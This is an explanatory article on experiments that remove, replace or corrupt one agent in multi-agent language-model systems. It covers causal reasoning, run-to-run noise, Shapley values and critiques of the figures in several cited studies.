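# Experiments that remove or corrupt one agent in a multi-agent language-model system

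## Teams of language-model agents and the logic of intervening on one of them

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of programs, each built on a large language model, that exchange messages to complete a task. Engineers build these systems to write software, analyse companies and search the web. To find out what one agent contributes, researchers can remove it, replace it with another or make it malfunction, then observe how the result and the other agents' behaviour change. Biologists use the same approach when they knock out a gene and study the effect on the organism.

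### Agents and their context

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text, and keeps nothing between calls. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes it as a stateless response generator. An agent is a language model that a programmer has given a role, instructions and often tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. It works in a loop, reading messages and then writing messages or taking actions.

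*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its model, the actions it can take, its memory, and a rule that maps its history to its next action. The history begins with the task. At each step the model picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the software appends both to the history. If the history exceeds the model's input limit, the software truncates it.

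An agent's context is the text it receives as input when it produces its next message. It usually contains the agent's role instructions, the task, the agent's own earlier messages, the output of its tools and messages from the other agents. An agent can get information about what its teammates are doing in a given run only from this context.

What an agent reads in its context can change its behaviour a great deal, even though the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. This is called in-context adaptation. Suppose an agent writes a function that crashes on an empty list, receives a message reporting the crash, and then writes a version that handles empty lists. A fresh run without the message may well bring the bug back.

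*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. It proves that for a transformer block, the repeating unit of these models, processing a stretch of context gives the same output as deleting that stretch and making a small, exactly specified change to the weights of one layer. This is only an equivalence, because the hardware never makes the change, which also differs from one word fragment to the next. The result explains why two agents that run on the same model can behave like two different models if their instructions and the text they have read differ.

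### Pipeline, debate and orchestrator

A team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models manage other language models, lists debate, the pipeline, and a manager with workers as the typical fixed arrangements.

In a pipeline, each agent hands its output to the next. The standard example is a team that writes a program. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of such a team. A planner turns the user's request into a structured plan, and a coder writes the program from the plan. A tester makes up test cases, runs the program on them and writes a report. If the program fails, the coder uses the report to revise it, and testing and revision continue until the program passes or the budget runs out. All the agents typically run on the same model.

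Three agents could also do the same job by debate. Each would write a program, then they would read and criticise each other's attempts and revise their own, for a set number of rounds or until they agree. Kim and colleagues call this decentralized because every agent can message every other and none is in charge.

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to the others and assembles their results. Here it would ask one worker for a plan, pass the plan to a second worker to code, and send the program to a third for testing. The workers never write to one another, so the coder learns about the plan only through the orchestrator. Kim and colleagues also tested hybrids, which add some direct links between workers, and a control in which agents work alone and a final step only joins their outputs.

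Teams do not always beat a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that teams with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than one agent with a matched budget on a set of financial analysis tasks, but 50.3% lower on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft. Removing an agent could therefore raise a team's score.

### Changing one agent

The researcher first runs the intact team on a set of tasks and records its score and messages. The researcher then changes one agent, keeps the other agents' instructions, models and links the same, reruns the tasks and compares the results.

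Removal means running the system without one agent, which many papers call agent ablation. Replacement keeps the agent's role and its links to other agents but runs it on a different model. Corruption keeps the agent in place but spoils its work. A faulty agent is made to produce errors while appearing to do its job, and an adversarial agent is instructed to lead the others to a wrong or harmful result.

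The score has to come from outside the team. If the tester's verdict decided whether a program counts as correct, removing the tester would also remove the means of measuring the result. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026), which studies a planner, an implementer and a reviewer, reserves a set of tests for the final evaluation and never shows them to the agents.

Most papers report the difference between the two scores. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) gives a typical table for a team of trading agents scored by the Sharpe ratio (return in excess of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates). In one configuration, the full team's ratio was 0.84. Removing the technical-analysis agent lowered it by 0.40, while removing the quantitative agent raised it by 0.41, which suggests that the quantitative agent was hurting the team's performance. But the effect of removing an agent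 also depends on the configuration. In another of the five configurations, removing the technical agent raised the ratio slightly, by 0.13.

Experimenters intervene even though every run leaves a complete transcript, because transcripts show only which things occur together. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. One gene causes the trait, so knocking it out weakens the trait, while the other only shares a cause with the trait, so knocking it out has no effect. In the programming team, good plans and good programs tend to appear together in the logs even if the coder ignores the plan, because easy requests produce both.

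### Independent mechanisms

Researchers also use interventions to find out whether the agents are distinct parts at all. The reasoning comes from the theory of causation. A causal model describes a system as a set of variables, each of which arises from its direct causes plus some random noise. The rule that produces X_i from its causes is called a mechanism and is written p(X_i | its causes), the probability of each value of X_i given the values of its causes.

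In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) state the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that a system consists of autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other. Because the modules do not influence each other, intervening on one mechanism p(X_i | its causes) leaves every other mechanism p(X_j | its causes) unchanged. They trace this assumption to the economist Trygve Haavelmo. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example that turning on a hose wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it.

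Take one pass through the programming team, and suppose the coder and the tester both see the user's request. The probability of a whole run is then a product with one factor for each agent:

p(plan, program, report | request) = p(plan | request) × p(program | request, plan) × p(report | request, program)

An intervention on the planner puts a new factor in the place of p(plan | request). If the agents are independent mechanisms, the other two factors stay exactly as they were. (The loop between coder and tester looks like a problem, since causal graphs of this kind may not contain cycles. Treating the first draft, the first report and the second draft as separate variables gets rid of it.)

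If the coder is independent of the planner, then changing the planner must not change how likely the coder is to write each program for a given request and plan. The coder's programs will still change when the planner does, because a new plan calls for a new program, but this doesn't count against the coder's independence. Schölkopf and colleagues stress that variables can depend heavily on each other while their mechanisms are independent.

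Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, set a stricter condition for a language model built from several modules. Intervening on one module must leave the output of another unchanged, P(H_i | do(H_j)) = P(H_i), where "do" marks an intervention. Their specialist modules did not feed one another, but they failed the condition at first because an always-active shared module linked them during training. The condition suits modules meant to work in parallel, but a pipeline would fail it by design because the coder is supposed to depend on the plan.

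Two components are distinct mechanisms exactly when someone can alter one and leave the other unchanged. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, add that when one mechanism changes, a good model of the system needs adjusting only in its description of that mechanism. The result of an intervention is harder to interpret with language-model agents, because removing one also changes what later agents have in their context, as *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proves, and those agents may adapt to the change.

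The other half of the principle, that modules should not inform each other, does not hold in many of these teams because their agents share a model. If the planner and coder run on the same model, studying how the planner handles ambiguous requests also reveals something about the coder, and upgrading the model changes every agent that uses it. The experiments can therefore at best establish that modules do not influence each other, and only for changes to one agent's role, instructions or messages.

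### Contribution and separateness

Papers in this literature tend to conflate how much an agent contributes to the team's result with whether it is a separate part. A drop in the score after an agent is removed or corrupted is evidence about its contribution, but does little to show whether it is separate.

Suppose that removing the planner cuts the share of correct programs from 80% to 50%. The coder may be following the same rule as before with less information, or it may have switched to a different, worse way of working. The drop is thirty points in either case, so one could distinguish the two explanations only by examining the coder's messages.

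A score that does not change is just as ambiguous. Kim and colleagues examined a PlanCraft task that a single agent completed in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. An orchestrated team split the job among an agent to research the recipe, an agent to check the inventory and an agent to do the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and the inventory was visible to everyone, so only the crafting agent was necessary. Removing the inventory checker could therefore leave the score unchanged because its work was unnecessary, even though it may be a separate part of the team. In another team, the score might hold steady because a remaining agent took over necessary work from the missing one.

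Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studies how integrated a team is without measuring each member's contribution. Groups of agents played a game in which each proposed a number and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Riedl measured synergy, the information about the group's future that the agents' current guesses provide together but not individually. Groups with plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination towards the goal. Groups whose agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do developed stable, complementary roles. Riedl does not try to show that a group beats a single agent at the game. The experiment also did not remove any agents, so it measures integration differently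 from the interventions described above.

Researchers can study an agent's contribution using only scores. To study separateness, they have to record what the other agents read and wrote, and compare how those agents respond to the same input with and without the intervention.

### Why one run is not enough

Language models produce text by sampling each word fragment from a probability distribution, so the same team given the same task will usually produce a different transcript each time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the behaviour of outside services that agents call and the design of the scoring rule as further sources of randomness. In the runs that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) examines, the transcripts diverged within the first few percent of the generated text, and small differences grew because each one changed the context for everything after it.

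*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software repairs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from sampling.

An intervention experiment compares two scores, and both contain this noise. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one intact run and one altered run has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a three-point drop after removing the tester would not be unusual even if the removal had no effect. Detecting a true two-point drop 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance threshold, takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark on each side. Scores are noisier on small task sets. Kim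 and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per configuration on two of their benchmarks, so a single task changing from success to failure lowers the score by five points.

An apparent effect can disappear when an experiment is repeated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a task on which one configuration seemed to beat another by 0.300. When the experimenters repeated the runs, both scored 0.800 every time. Lyu and colleagues guarded against such chance results by running each reworded programming problem ten times and counting it as a failure only if the team failed all ten.

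The same caution applies to the other agents' messages. Two intact runs already differ in wording and often in approach, so a change in what the coder writes after the planner is removed counts as an effect only if it is larger than the differences among intact runs.

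## Removing one agent from a working pipeline

A researcher who removes an agent must decide what, if anything, replaces it. This choice greatly affects the result, yet papers often discuss it in only one sentence.

### A removal experiment step by step

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a team of agents that answers everyday questions from public datasets, such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. One agent clarifies the question, another finds a dataset, a third writes and runs the analysis, and a fourth writes the report. An orchestrator calls them in turn and passes the results along.

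The experimenters removed each of the four agents in turn and left the orchestrator to do the missing agent's work. The full and reduced teams answered the same 50 questions, and the experimenters repeated this with five different models running the agents. For each question, a separate language model compared the two teams' reports but was not told which team had written which. It picked the better report on factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence, and then overall. The win rate is the share of questions on which the full team's report won, with a tie counting as half a win.

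Depending on the model, the full team won 76% to 100% of the overall comparisons against the team without the analysis agent, and 79.5% to 98% against the team without the discovery agent. Two equally good teams would each win 50%, though with 50 questions chance alone can easily move that figure to between 36% and 64%. So both agents clearly helped, although a win rate does not measure by how much.

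The evidence for the other agents is weaker. With GPT-4o Mini, the full team's win rates against the team without the report agent were 44% on factual consistency, 46% on coherence, 62% on relevance and 68% on completeness, and only the completeness result is outside the range expected by chance. Against the team without the analysis agent, the full team won 42% of comparisons on factual consistency, so the judge more often picked the report written without that agent. Montazeri and colleagues nevertheless interpret this result as a sign that the small model depends on the analysis agent for its facts.

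The judge's instructions also favor the full team. They define completeness as coverage of "intent clarification, data sourcing, analysis steps, and conclusions", which is close to a list of the agents' jobs, so a team with no clarification agent will tend to lose on completeness even when its answer is right. Factual consistency concerns contradictions within the report. The judge does not check the answer against the data, so the experiment can't establish whether removing an agent makes the answers wrong.

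Some of the rates must also be based on fewer than 50 questions. With ties counted as half a point, 50 questions can only produce whole percentages, but the rates for Llama 3.3 without the discovery agent are 69.2%, 82.1%, 61.5% and 87.2%, which fit 39 questions. If the other eleven runs crashed, leaving them out would hide the worst effects of removing the agent. The experimenters give no figures for Grok 3 Mini without the report agent because, they say, the model had difficulty producing a report without it.

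### What takes the missing agent's place

In *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) removed agents one at a time from InteractGen, a system that runs a group of service robots in an office. A Perceiver keeps track of the surroundings, a Planner breaks a request into steps, an Assigner gives the steps to robots or people, a Validator checks the assignments, and a Manager reviews what happened and asks for clarification. For each removal, they added a minimal prompt to the Assigner to cover the missing agent's job. The success rate fell from 68% to 45% without the Planner, 58% without the Perceiver, 60% without the Validator and 61% without the Manager.

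Sun and colleagues call the five-agent design "structurally indispensable", but they never removed the Assigner, which had to run the substitutes for the other agents. Removing an agent could also change the model that did its work. The Validator and Manager run on DeepSeek-R1 and the Assigner on GPT-4o, so removing the Validator moved the checking to a different model as well as a shorter prompt. The 68% baseline is also uncertain. Elsewhere they report that the full system scores 77% in simulation and 70% in the real office, while 68% is the simulated score of a version whose Planner runs on GPT-4o instead of their specially trained model. If 77% is the right comparison, every loss is nine points larger.

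*SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) removes each agent in a different way. The SAGE system uses three agents to build fraud detectors. A profiling agent summarises the dataset, a planning agent picks an algorithm and writes the first training program, and an optimisation agent revises the program up to 20 times. To remove the profiling agent, the experimenters withheld its summary from the others. For the planning agent, they replaced its choice with a fixed algorithm, a random forest. For the optimisation agent, they skipped the revisions and scored the first program.

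The full team had an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent with the share of frauds caught, of 0.782. The score fell to 0.674 without the profiling agent, 0.580 without the planning agent and 0.499 without the optimisation agent. These are means over five random seeds, each with its own split of the data. The standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.045, so random variation is unlikely to explain the losses.

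Chen and colleagues then rank the agents by these losses, but the losses don't justify the ranking. The planning agent's loss depends on which algorithm replaced it. The dataset has many missing values, and SAGE's prompt recommends a different algorithm, XGBoost, for handling them. A better default might have made the same agent look much less important.

Other experimenters remove an agent without replacing it. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Agents*, did this with a team of agents that writes university course materials, which experienced instructors rated from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.01 to 2.75 without the teaching-faculty agent, 2.80 without the instructional designer and 2.91 without the teaching assistant. Some individual ratings changed much more, in both directions. Removing the teaching assistant lowered the rating of the slides from 2.79 to 1.83 but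 raised the rating of the whole package from 2.78 to 3.86. It is hard to see why the package would improve by about a point when its slides got about a point worse, and some of this is probably noise in the ratings.

Another variant merges two agents into one, which keeps all the work and removes only the division of labour. *RoadMapper* (2026) merges two critics, one for logic and one for level of detail, and the results get worse. This is evidence that splitting the criticism helped. Deleting either critic could not have shown this, because it would also have removed that critic's work.

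### Substitutes that fill the gap

All of these designs measure the same kind of difference. Write V(x) for the team's expected score when x does the agent's job, where x can also be nothing. Then

measured loss = V(agent) − V(substitute) = [V(agent) − V(nothing)] − [V(substitute) − V(nothing)]

The first bracket is how much the job contributes to the team. The second is how much of that contribution the substitute recovers, so with a good substitute, the measurement includes compensation for the removed agent.

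Deleting the planner from the programming team lowered its share of correct programs from 80% to 50%. If the researcher had also told the coder to plan before writing, and the team had scored 74%, the measured loss would have been 6 points instead of 30, because the extra instruction would have recovered the other 24. The 6-point loss is the relevant figure for an engineer deciding whether to pay for a separate planner, and the 30-point loss for someone who wants to know whether planning matters. To measure both, the researcher has to run a deletion and a substitution on the same agent, much as *Agents that Matter* (2026) does with deletion and replacement.

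*NetAgent* (2026), a system that looks for attacks in network traffic, shows how much the loss from removing a component depends on what else can do its job. Removing the knowledge base of known attacks lowered F1 by 5.39 points when the agents also had trained classifiers, and by 68.94 points when they didn't.

A substitute also spoils the test of whether the agents are separate parts, since that test requires the other agents' instructions to stay the same. In InteractGen, the Assigner receives new instructions and a second job. If its assignments then get worse, the cause could be the missing plan or the added prompt. One could check this by adding the same prompt to the Assigner in the intact team. Any compensation by the remaining agents themselves is in addition to what the experimenter supplied.

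In SAGE, the optimisation agent is a less obvious substitute for the removed agent, because it can switch algorithms. When the experimenters imposed a random forest, it had up to 20 chances to undo their choice. The score of 0.580 was measured after those attempts.

### Losses from a broken workflow

The opposite error, overestimating an agent's own contribution, is also common. Removing an agent can disable something the other agents need to work at all, and performance then falls by more than the agent itself contributed.

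In *Flow-of-Action*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a team of agents that diagnoses faults in an online shop. A main agent investigates, while an ActionAgent proposes next steps, an ObAgent interprets what the tools return, and a JudgeAgent decides whether the team has found the cause. On 90 injected faults, with all agents using GPT-3.5-Turbo, the full team's accuracy was 54.06%. It fell to 33.67% without the ActionAgent, 34.39% without the ObAgent and 35.00% without the JudgeAgent. These three results differ by only about one fault, so they do not show which agent matters most.

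When the JudgeAgent decides that the team has found the cause, the software adds "announce the result" to the main agent's options. Without the JudgeAgent, the average investigation lasted the maximum of 20 steps. The main agent apparently could no longer end an investigation early, which could explain much of the drop even if the JudgeAgent's judgement added little. A fairer test would remove the JudgeAgent but let the main agent announce a result at any step.

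The ActionAgent's result has a similar problem. The agent supplies most of the options on a list from which the main agent chooses. When Pei and colleagues removed the whole list, accuracy was 42.34%, almost nine points higher than when they kept the list and removed only the ActionAgent. Much of the ActionAgent's apparent contribution therefore seems to reflect the harm of leaving the main agent with an incomplete list.

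Tools raise the same difficulty. In PublicAgent, only the analysis agent uses the environment for running code. If removing the agent also removed the environment, the orchestrator had to report on data it could not analyse. Montazeri and colleagues count 243 to 280 instances of complete failure after removing the discovery or analysis agent, but they take these from the judge's explanations. Five models and 50 questions yield only 250 reports per removed agent, so 280 cannot be the number of failed reports.

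Removing an agent can also change the goal that the other agents work towards. SAGE's profiling agent sets the minimum share of frauds that a detector must catch, and on the dataset in the experiment it lowered this from the default of 85% to 75%. Withholding its output presumably restored the default. The optimisation agent would then have favoured detectors that catch more frauds but also raise more false alarms, which can lower F1 even if the profiling agent's summary contained nothing else useful to the optimisation agent.

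### Removing one agent and removing all of them

Removing agents one at a time and then all together can provide some evidence about redundancy. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-KCL*, did both with a system that maps which mathematical topics depend on which. The system is built around an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate maps and keeps the best. After each round, one agent adjusts how many of the best candidates survive, and two others adjust how strongly the search adds or deletes links.

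Performance is measured by a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Averaged over three datasets from real learners, the loss was 0.273 for the full system, between 0.296 and 0.303 with one agent removed, and 0.379 with all three removed. Jiang and colleagues report these increases as about 2% to 3% and 10.63%, which are percentage points. In relative terms, the loss rose by 8% to 11% with one agent removed and by 39% with all three removed.

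If the agents' contributions simply added up, removing all three would have lowered the score by 2.30 + 2.80 + 3.03 = 8.13 points. The actual drop was 2.5 points larger, as one would expect if the agents partly cover for one another. In the extreme case of two reviewers who each catch every bug, removing either one would not change the score, so single removals would make both look useless even though removing both would lower the score a great deal.

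But the average hides a disagreement among the datasets:

| Dataset | Sum of the three single-removal losses (points) | Loss with all three removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LPR-RWD | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| LPR-RWD1 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| LPR-RWD2 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

The first dataset fits redundancy very well. The third shows the opposite pattern, which arises when agents depend on each other, so that removing just one loses most of the benefit. This pattern may also be noise, because the full system's loss on that dataset had a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, and the removal results are reported without any measure of spread.

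Even where the pattern is clear, it does not show how the redundancy works. Two agents may have been making overlapping adjustments all along, or the remaining agents may have changed their settings once the third was gone, which they could do because every agent sees how the loss changed in the last round. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the settings the agents chose in the full and reduced systems. Finding out which agents overlap would also require removing them in pairs. The experiment covers five of the eight possible teams, but calculating the Shapley value, an agent's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which a team could be assembled, requires all eight.

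The 10.63-point figure also overstates what language models add. Without agents, the search did worse on all three datasets than two ordinary optimisers that use no language model, which suggests that it works badly when nothing adjusts its controls. The full system beats the better of those optimisers by 3.9 points. Replacing the agents with a simple rule or a random schedule would have been a useful comparison.

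### Whether every agent is necessary

Most of these papers found that scores fell on particular tasks when a particular substitute replaced an agent, and concluded that every agent is necessary. But InteractGen without its Manager still completed nine-tenths as many tasks as the full team. To establish that an agent is necessary, an experiment would have to show that no simpler arrangement does as well, and the obvious one to test is a single agent with the same information and budget.

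When the papers include a single agent for comparison, it usually lacks something the team has. In *Flow-of-Action*, a standard single agent scored 19.17% and the team scored 54.06%, but the team also had a library of written diagnostic procedures. Without the library, the team scored 15.39%, less than the single agent. The procedures evidently mattered more than any one helper, but there is no comparison with a single agent that has them. SAGE's single-agent baseline scored 0.330 on the dataset used for the removals, but it had only one attempt at the program, while the team could make up to 20 revisions. Yao and colleagues' single agent scored 2.33, below every team with one role missing.

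*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) shows that when all the agents run on the same model, one model can play every role in turn. Given the same instructions and history at each step, it produces the same distribution of transcripts as the team. A role may therefore be valuable even without a separate agent to fill it.

Evidence is mixed on whether a team outperforms a single agent with the same budget. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) cites a study in which a planner, an executor and a critic did no better than a single agent with the same total number of model calls. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) matched the budgets task by task and found that the team, after automatic tuning of its workflow, outperformed the single agent by 7% to 12%, depending on the model. Teams can therefore do better on an equal budget, but a removal experiment alone does not show that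 they do.

The effect of removing an agent also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets but ran the removals on only one, where changing the language model moves F1 by 12.85%, compared with about 2% or less on each of the others. On a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, a single call to a language model scored 0.932 and the full team 0.966. Removing an agent there is unlikely to lower the score by the 14% to 36% seen on the harder dataset.

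The choice of judge also matters. Yao and colleagues had both language models and instructors rate their course materials. The models' average scores mostly clustered around 3 out of 5, while the instructors distinguished much more between good and bad work, so the experimenters relied on the instructors. PublicAgent's judge had to compare two reports, which makes it harder to give everything a middling score, but there are no human ratings to check its choices against.

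Finally, an agent can be useful even if removing it barely changes accuracy. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a team of agents that write to a shared board while a control unit selects which of them act in each round. Removing the control unit changed accuracy by about half a point or less on three benchmarks, with slight increases on two of them. However, the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process and users pay for, rose to between 3 and 4.5 times the original number.

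## Deletion, imagined absence and replacement compared on the same agents

*Agents that Matter*, by Lu, Huang and colleagues, compares four interventions on the same agents: deleting each agent, asking a language model to imagine its absence, running it on a different model, and rewriting its instructions. The removal studies above each used a different team, task and substitute, so comparing their results does not show how much an agent's apparent importance depends on the kind of intervention.

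### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Suppose an experimenter has altered some set S of the agents in a team. Write ν(S) for the team's expected score in that state, so that ν(∅) is the score of the intact team. Lu and colleagues define the effect of intervening on agent i as

φ_i = Σ w_i(S) × [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The bracket is the change in score when the experimenter alters i in addition to the agents in S, and w_i(S) is the weight of that comparison. The value of ν depends on what "altering" means, such as deletion or a new model, and on what the score measures, such as correct answers or cost. An agent therefore has a different φ for each combination of intervention, weights and measure.

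The leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the intact team, which leaves a single comparison, ν({i}) − ν(∅). The Shapley value uses every possible S. It is the average change in score when agent i's turn comes, over all the orders in which the experimenter could alter the agents one by one. For n agents, the weight is

w_i(S) = 1 / [n × (number of sets of size |S| that can be formed from the other n − 1 agents)]

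A team of six needs seven scores for all its leave-one-out values, but 64 for its Shapley values.

In this notation, a negative φ means the intervention lowers the score. For deletion, the agent's contribution is −φ.

The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value can disagree. Suppose two agents with the same skill each solve 60% of the tasks alone. Together they also solve 60%, and an empty team solves none. Deleting either agent from the pair leaves the team's score unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0. The Shapley value averages the loss over both orders of deletion. Deleting agent A first leaves the team's score at 0.6, while deleting it second lowers the score from 0.6 to 0. The average loss is 0.3, so each agent has a Shapley value of 0.3 as a contribution, or −0.3 in the notation above.

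The two Shapley values add up to 0.6, the difference between the full team's score and an empty team's. Shapley values always add up to this difference, which makes them suitable for dividing credit. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0 here, even though the pair produces the whole gain. But an engineer deciding whether to stop paying for one of the agents needs the leave-one-out score, because the Shapley value also counts what happens in a team of one, which nobody may intend to run.

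### The teams and tasks

Lu and colleagues built their teams with Kim and colleagues' software and used four benchmarks. PlanCraft consists of the Minecraft planning tasks described earlier. WorkBench consists of office requests involving calendars, email, web analytics, projects and customer records, and a request counts as fulfilled if the databases end up in the right state. BrowseComp-Plus has difficult research questions about a fixed collection of some 100,000 documents, and LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems with hidden tests.

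They ran each benchmark with the four team topologies from Kim and colleagues: agents working alone, peers, an orchestrator with workers, and an orchestrator whose workers are also linked to each other. The teams had four or five workers, plus the orchestrator where there was one. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 in the main experiments. They estimated the scores on 100 tasks per benchmark, kept another 200 to test what happened when they acted on the results, and ran everything three times.

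Differences in the agents' tools, as well as their instructions, greatly affect the results. On LiveCodeBench, only the Coder can write to the team's program and only the Tester can run it, while the Planner and the Reviewer can do neither. On WorkBench, three agents each have sole access to one kind of tool, but the other two have the same role and the same access to email and customer records.

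Trying every combination of deletions is expensive. On BrowseComp-Plus it cost about $4,165 per repetition, compared with $1,857 for the leave-one-out scores alone.

### Deleting an agent and changing its model

Deletion had a negative Shapley value in 73 (91%) of the 80 agent-team combinations across four benchmarks and four topologies. The largest losses came from agents whose work no other agent could do. In every team with an orchestrator, the orchestrator had the most negative value, between −0.16 and −0.34. In the LiveCodeBench teams without an orchestrator, the Coder's values were −0.62 and −0.64.

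These losses partly reflect broken workflows, as did some of the losses in the previous section. A team without its Coder cannot submit a program, however good its plan, and teams without their orchestrator score at or near zero.

Replacement helps separate an agent's work on the task from its role in keeping the system running. The experimenters substituted GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the company that makes GPT-5.4. Replacing the orchestrator's model changed success by between −0.04 and +0.03, so the teams needed an orchestrator, but either model worked about equally well in that role. Replacing the Coder's model lowered success in all four topologies, so the Coder's importance depends on the quality of its model as well as on its exclusive access to the program.

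Replacement usually had a small effect. Its median size was 0.012, against 0.026 for deletion, and it raised the score in 46% of cases.

To compare how concentrated importance is, Lu and colleagues calculated a normalised entropy. They divided each agent's absolute Shapley value by the sum of these values across the team to get a share p_i, then computed −Σ p_i log p_i / log n. The result is 1 if all n agents matter equally and 0 if only one matters.

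| Benchmark | Intervention | Alone | Peers | Orchestrator | Orchestrator and peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | Deletion | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| | Replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| WorkBench | Deletion | 0.976 | 0.865 | 0.739 | 0.670 |
| | Replacement | 0.815 | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Deletion | 0.948 | 0.986 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| | Replacement | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.895 |
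| LiveCodeBench | Deletion | 0.107 | 0.148 | 0.481 | 0.483 |
| | Replacement | 0.315 | 0.632 | 0.754 | 0.662 |

Replacement spreads importance more evenly in all eight teams with an orchestrator, but in only three of the eight teams without one. The pattern therefore comes mostly from orchestrators, which a team cannot do without but can easily replace.

High entropy is also weak evidence that the agents matter equally, because entropy ignores how large the effects are. If six agents' effects were only random noise around zero, their entropy would average about 0.85. Most of the replacement figures for teams with an orchestrator are close to that, and a median effect of 0.012 is about one task in a hundred. In many of these teams, the new model may have made no measurable difference.

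The result also depends on the replacement model. In an experiment on PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the original agents' model. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well in most cases. Agents running on Llama-3.2-3B took almost no useful actions, so switching an agent to this model was much like deleting the agent.

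Rewriting the agents' prompts produces a different ranking again. An automatic optimiser wrote a longer prompt for each agent, which raised success in 61% of cases. The Coder gained only 0.02 to 0.03 from its new prompt, although it was by far the most important worker under deletion. The difference matters because an earlier method uses deletion to decide whose prompt to improve. When the experimenters improved one agent's prompt per team, the average success rate was 44.2% if they chose the agent by deletion and 48.0% if they chose it by the leave-one-out effect of the new prompt.

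### When the cheaper score gives the same ranking

Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores and Shapley values often rank the agents similarly. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.82 for deletion and 0.66 for replacement.

Some of this agreement arises because any sensible measure ranks the Coder or the orchestrator first when deleting it stops the team from working. Recalculating the Shapley values with that agent always present lowered the correlation among the other agents by 0.113 on average.

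On WorkBench, the correlation for deletion was only 0.50 when agents worked alone and 0.10 when they communicated as peers. Two of the five agents have the same role, like the pair in the example, and adding the second brought no further gain. With an orchestrator, the correlation was 0.90, even though the two agents still shared a role.

But the shared role can't be the whole explanation, because most of the WorkBench agents had leave-one-out scores near zero, including some with tools that no other agent had. The peer team solved only about 20% of the tasks in the later tests. If it did about as well on the 100 tasks used for the scores, each specialist was needed for only a handful of successes, and random variation could easily hide its contribution. Rankings of five agents are also very coarse, and two random orderings would have a correlation of 0.50 or more about 22% of the time.

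*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) provides further evidence that leave-one-out scores understate agents whose work others can redo. In one team that answers medical safety questions, one agent extracts the facts of the case, another assesses the risk, and a third decides what the patient should do next. When the experimenters made each agent in turn produce serious errors, the risk assessor accounted for 35% of the total loss and the fact extractor for 33%. When they deleted each agent instead, the risk assessor accounted for 5%, the fact extractor for 15%, and the agent that decides the next step for 78%.

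Shares have to add up to 100%, so the large damage from deleting that third agent reduces every other agent's share. However, this does not explain why the risk assessor fell so far behind the fact extractor. The third agent could probably assess the risk itself when no assessment arrived, but a bad assessment misled it. Jiang and colleagues attribute such mismatches to agents that rebuild or repair missing work.

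The disagreement seems to matter little if the only goal is to choose which agents to change. Lu and colleagues altered agents one after another in the order each ranking gave and averaged the success rate over all the stages. The average for the leave-one-out order was only 0.004 worse than for the Shapley order, compared with a typical average of 0.38, and the leave-one-out order took 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens to compute.

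### How deleting an agent can raise the score

When Lu and colleagues deleted the agent with the most favourable leave-one-out score from each WorkBench team, success rose by 3.5 percentage points on average and token use fell by 26.5%. The rise in success seems to conflict with their Shapley values for deletion. Only seven of the 80 were positive, and none was above 0.017 (1.7 percentage points).

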